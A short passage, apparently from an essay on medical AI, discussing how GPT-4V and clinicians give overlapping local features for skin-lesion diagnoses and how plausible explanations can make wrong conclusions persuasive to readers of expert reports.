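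A sensible local reason proves little. GPT-4V could find features to support wrong diagnoses that it had not made, and an expert given the same instruction could probably do so too. Honest experts also disagree about local features, as the dermoscopy specialists in Argenziano and colleagues' exercise did. In the 2024 trial, clinicians chose features from a list to explain their diagnoses before they had any help from the model. The average overlap between two clinicians who judged the same lesion was only 0.28, on a scale from 0 (no shared features) to 1 (identical choices). Some of them had reached different diagnoses, which would lower the figure. The model's average overlap with the clinicians was almost the same, at 0.27, so its reasons were about as similar to a clinician's as those of another clinician.

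The results apply most directly to colleagues who read an expert's report. Much like the physicians in these trials, they receive a conclusion with local features, which may make a wrong conclusion more convincing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu's view that experts can check an explanation against what they know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. A second radiologist could reduce this risk by reading the image and recording a diagnosis before opening the first radiologist's report.
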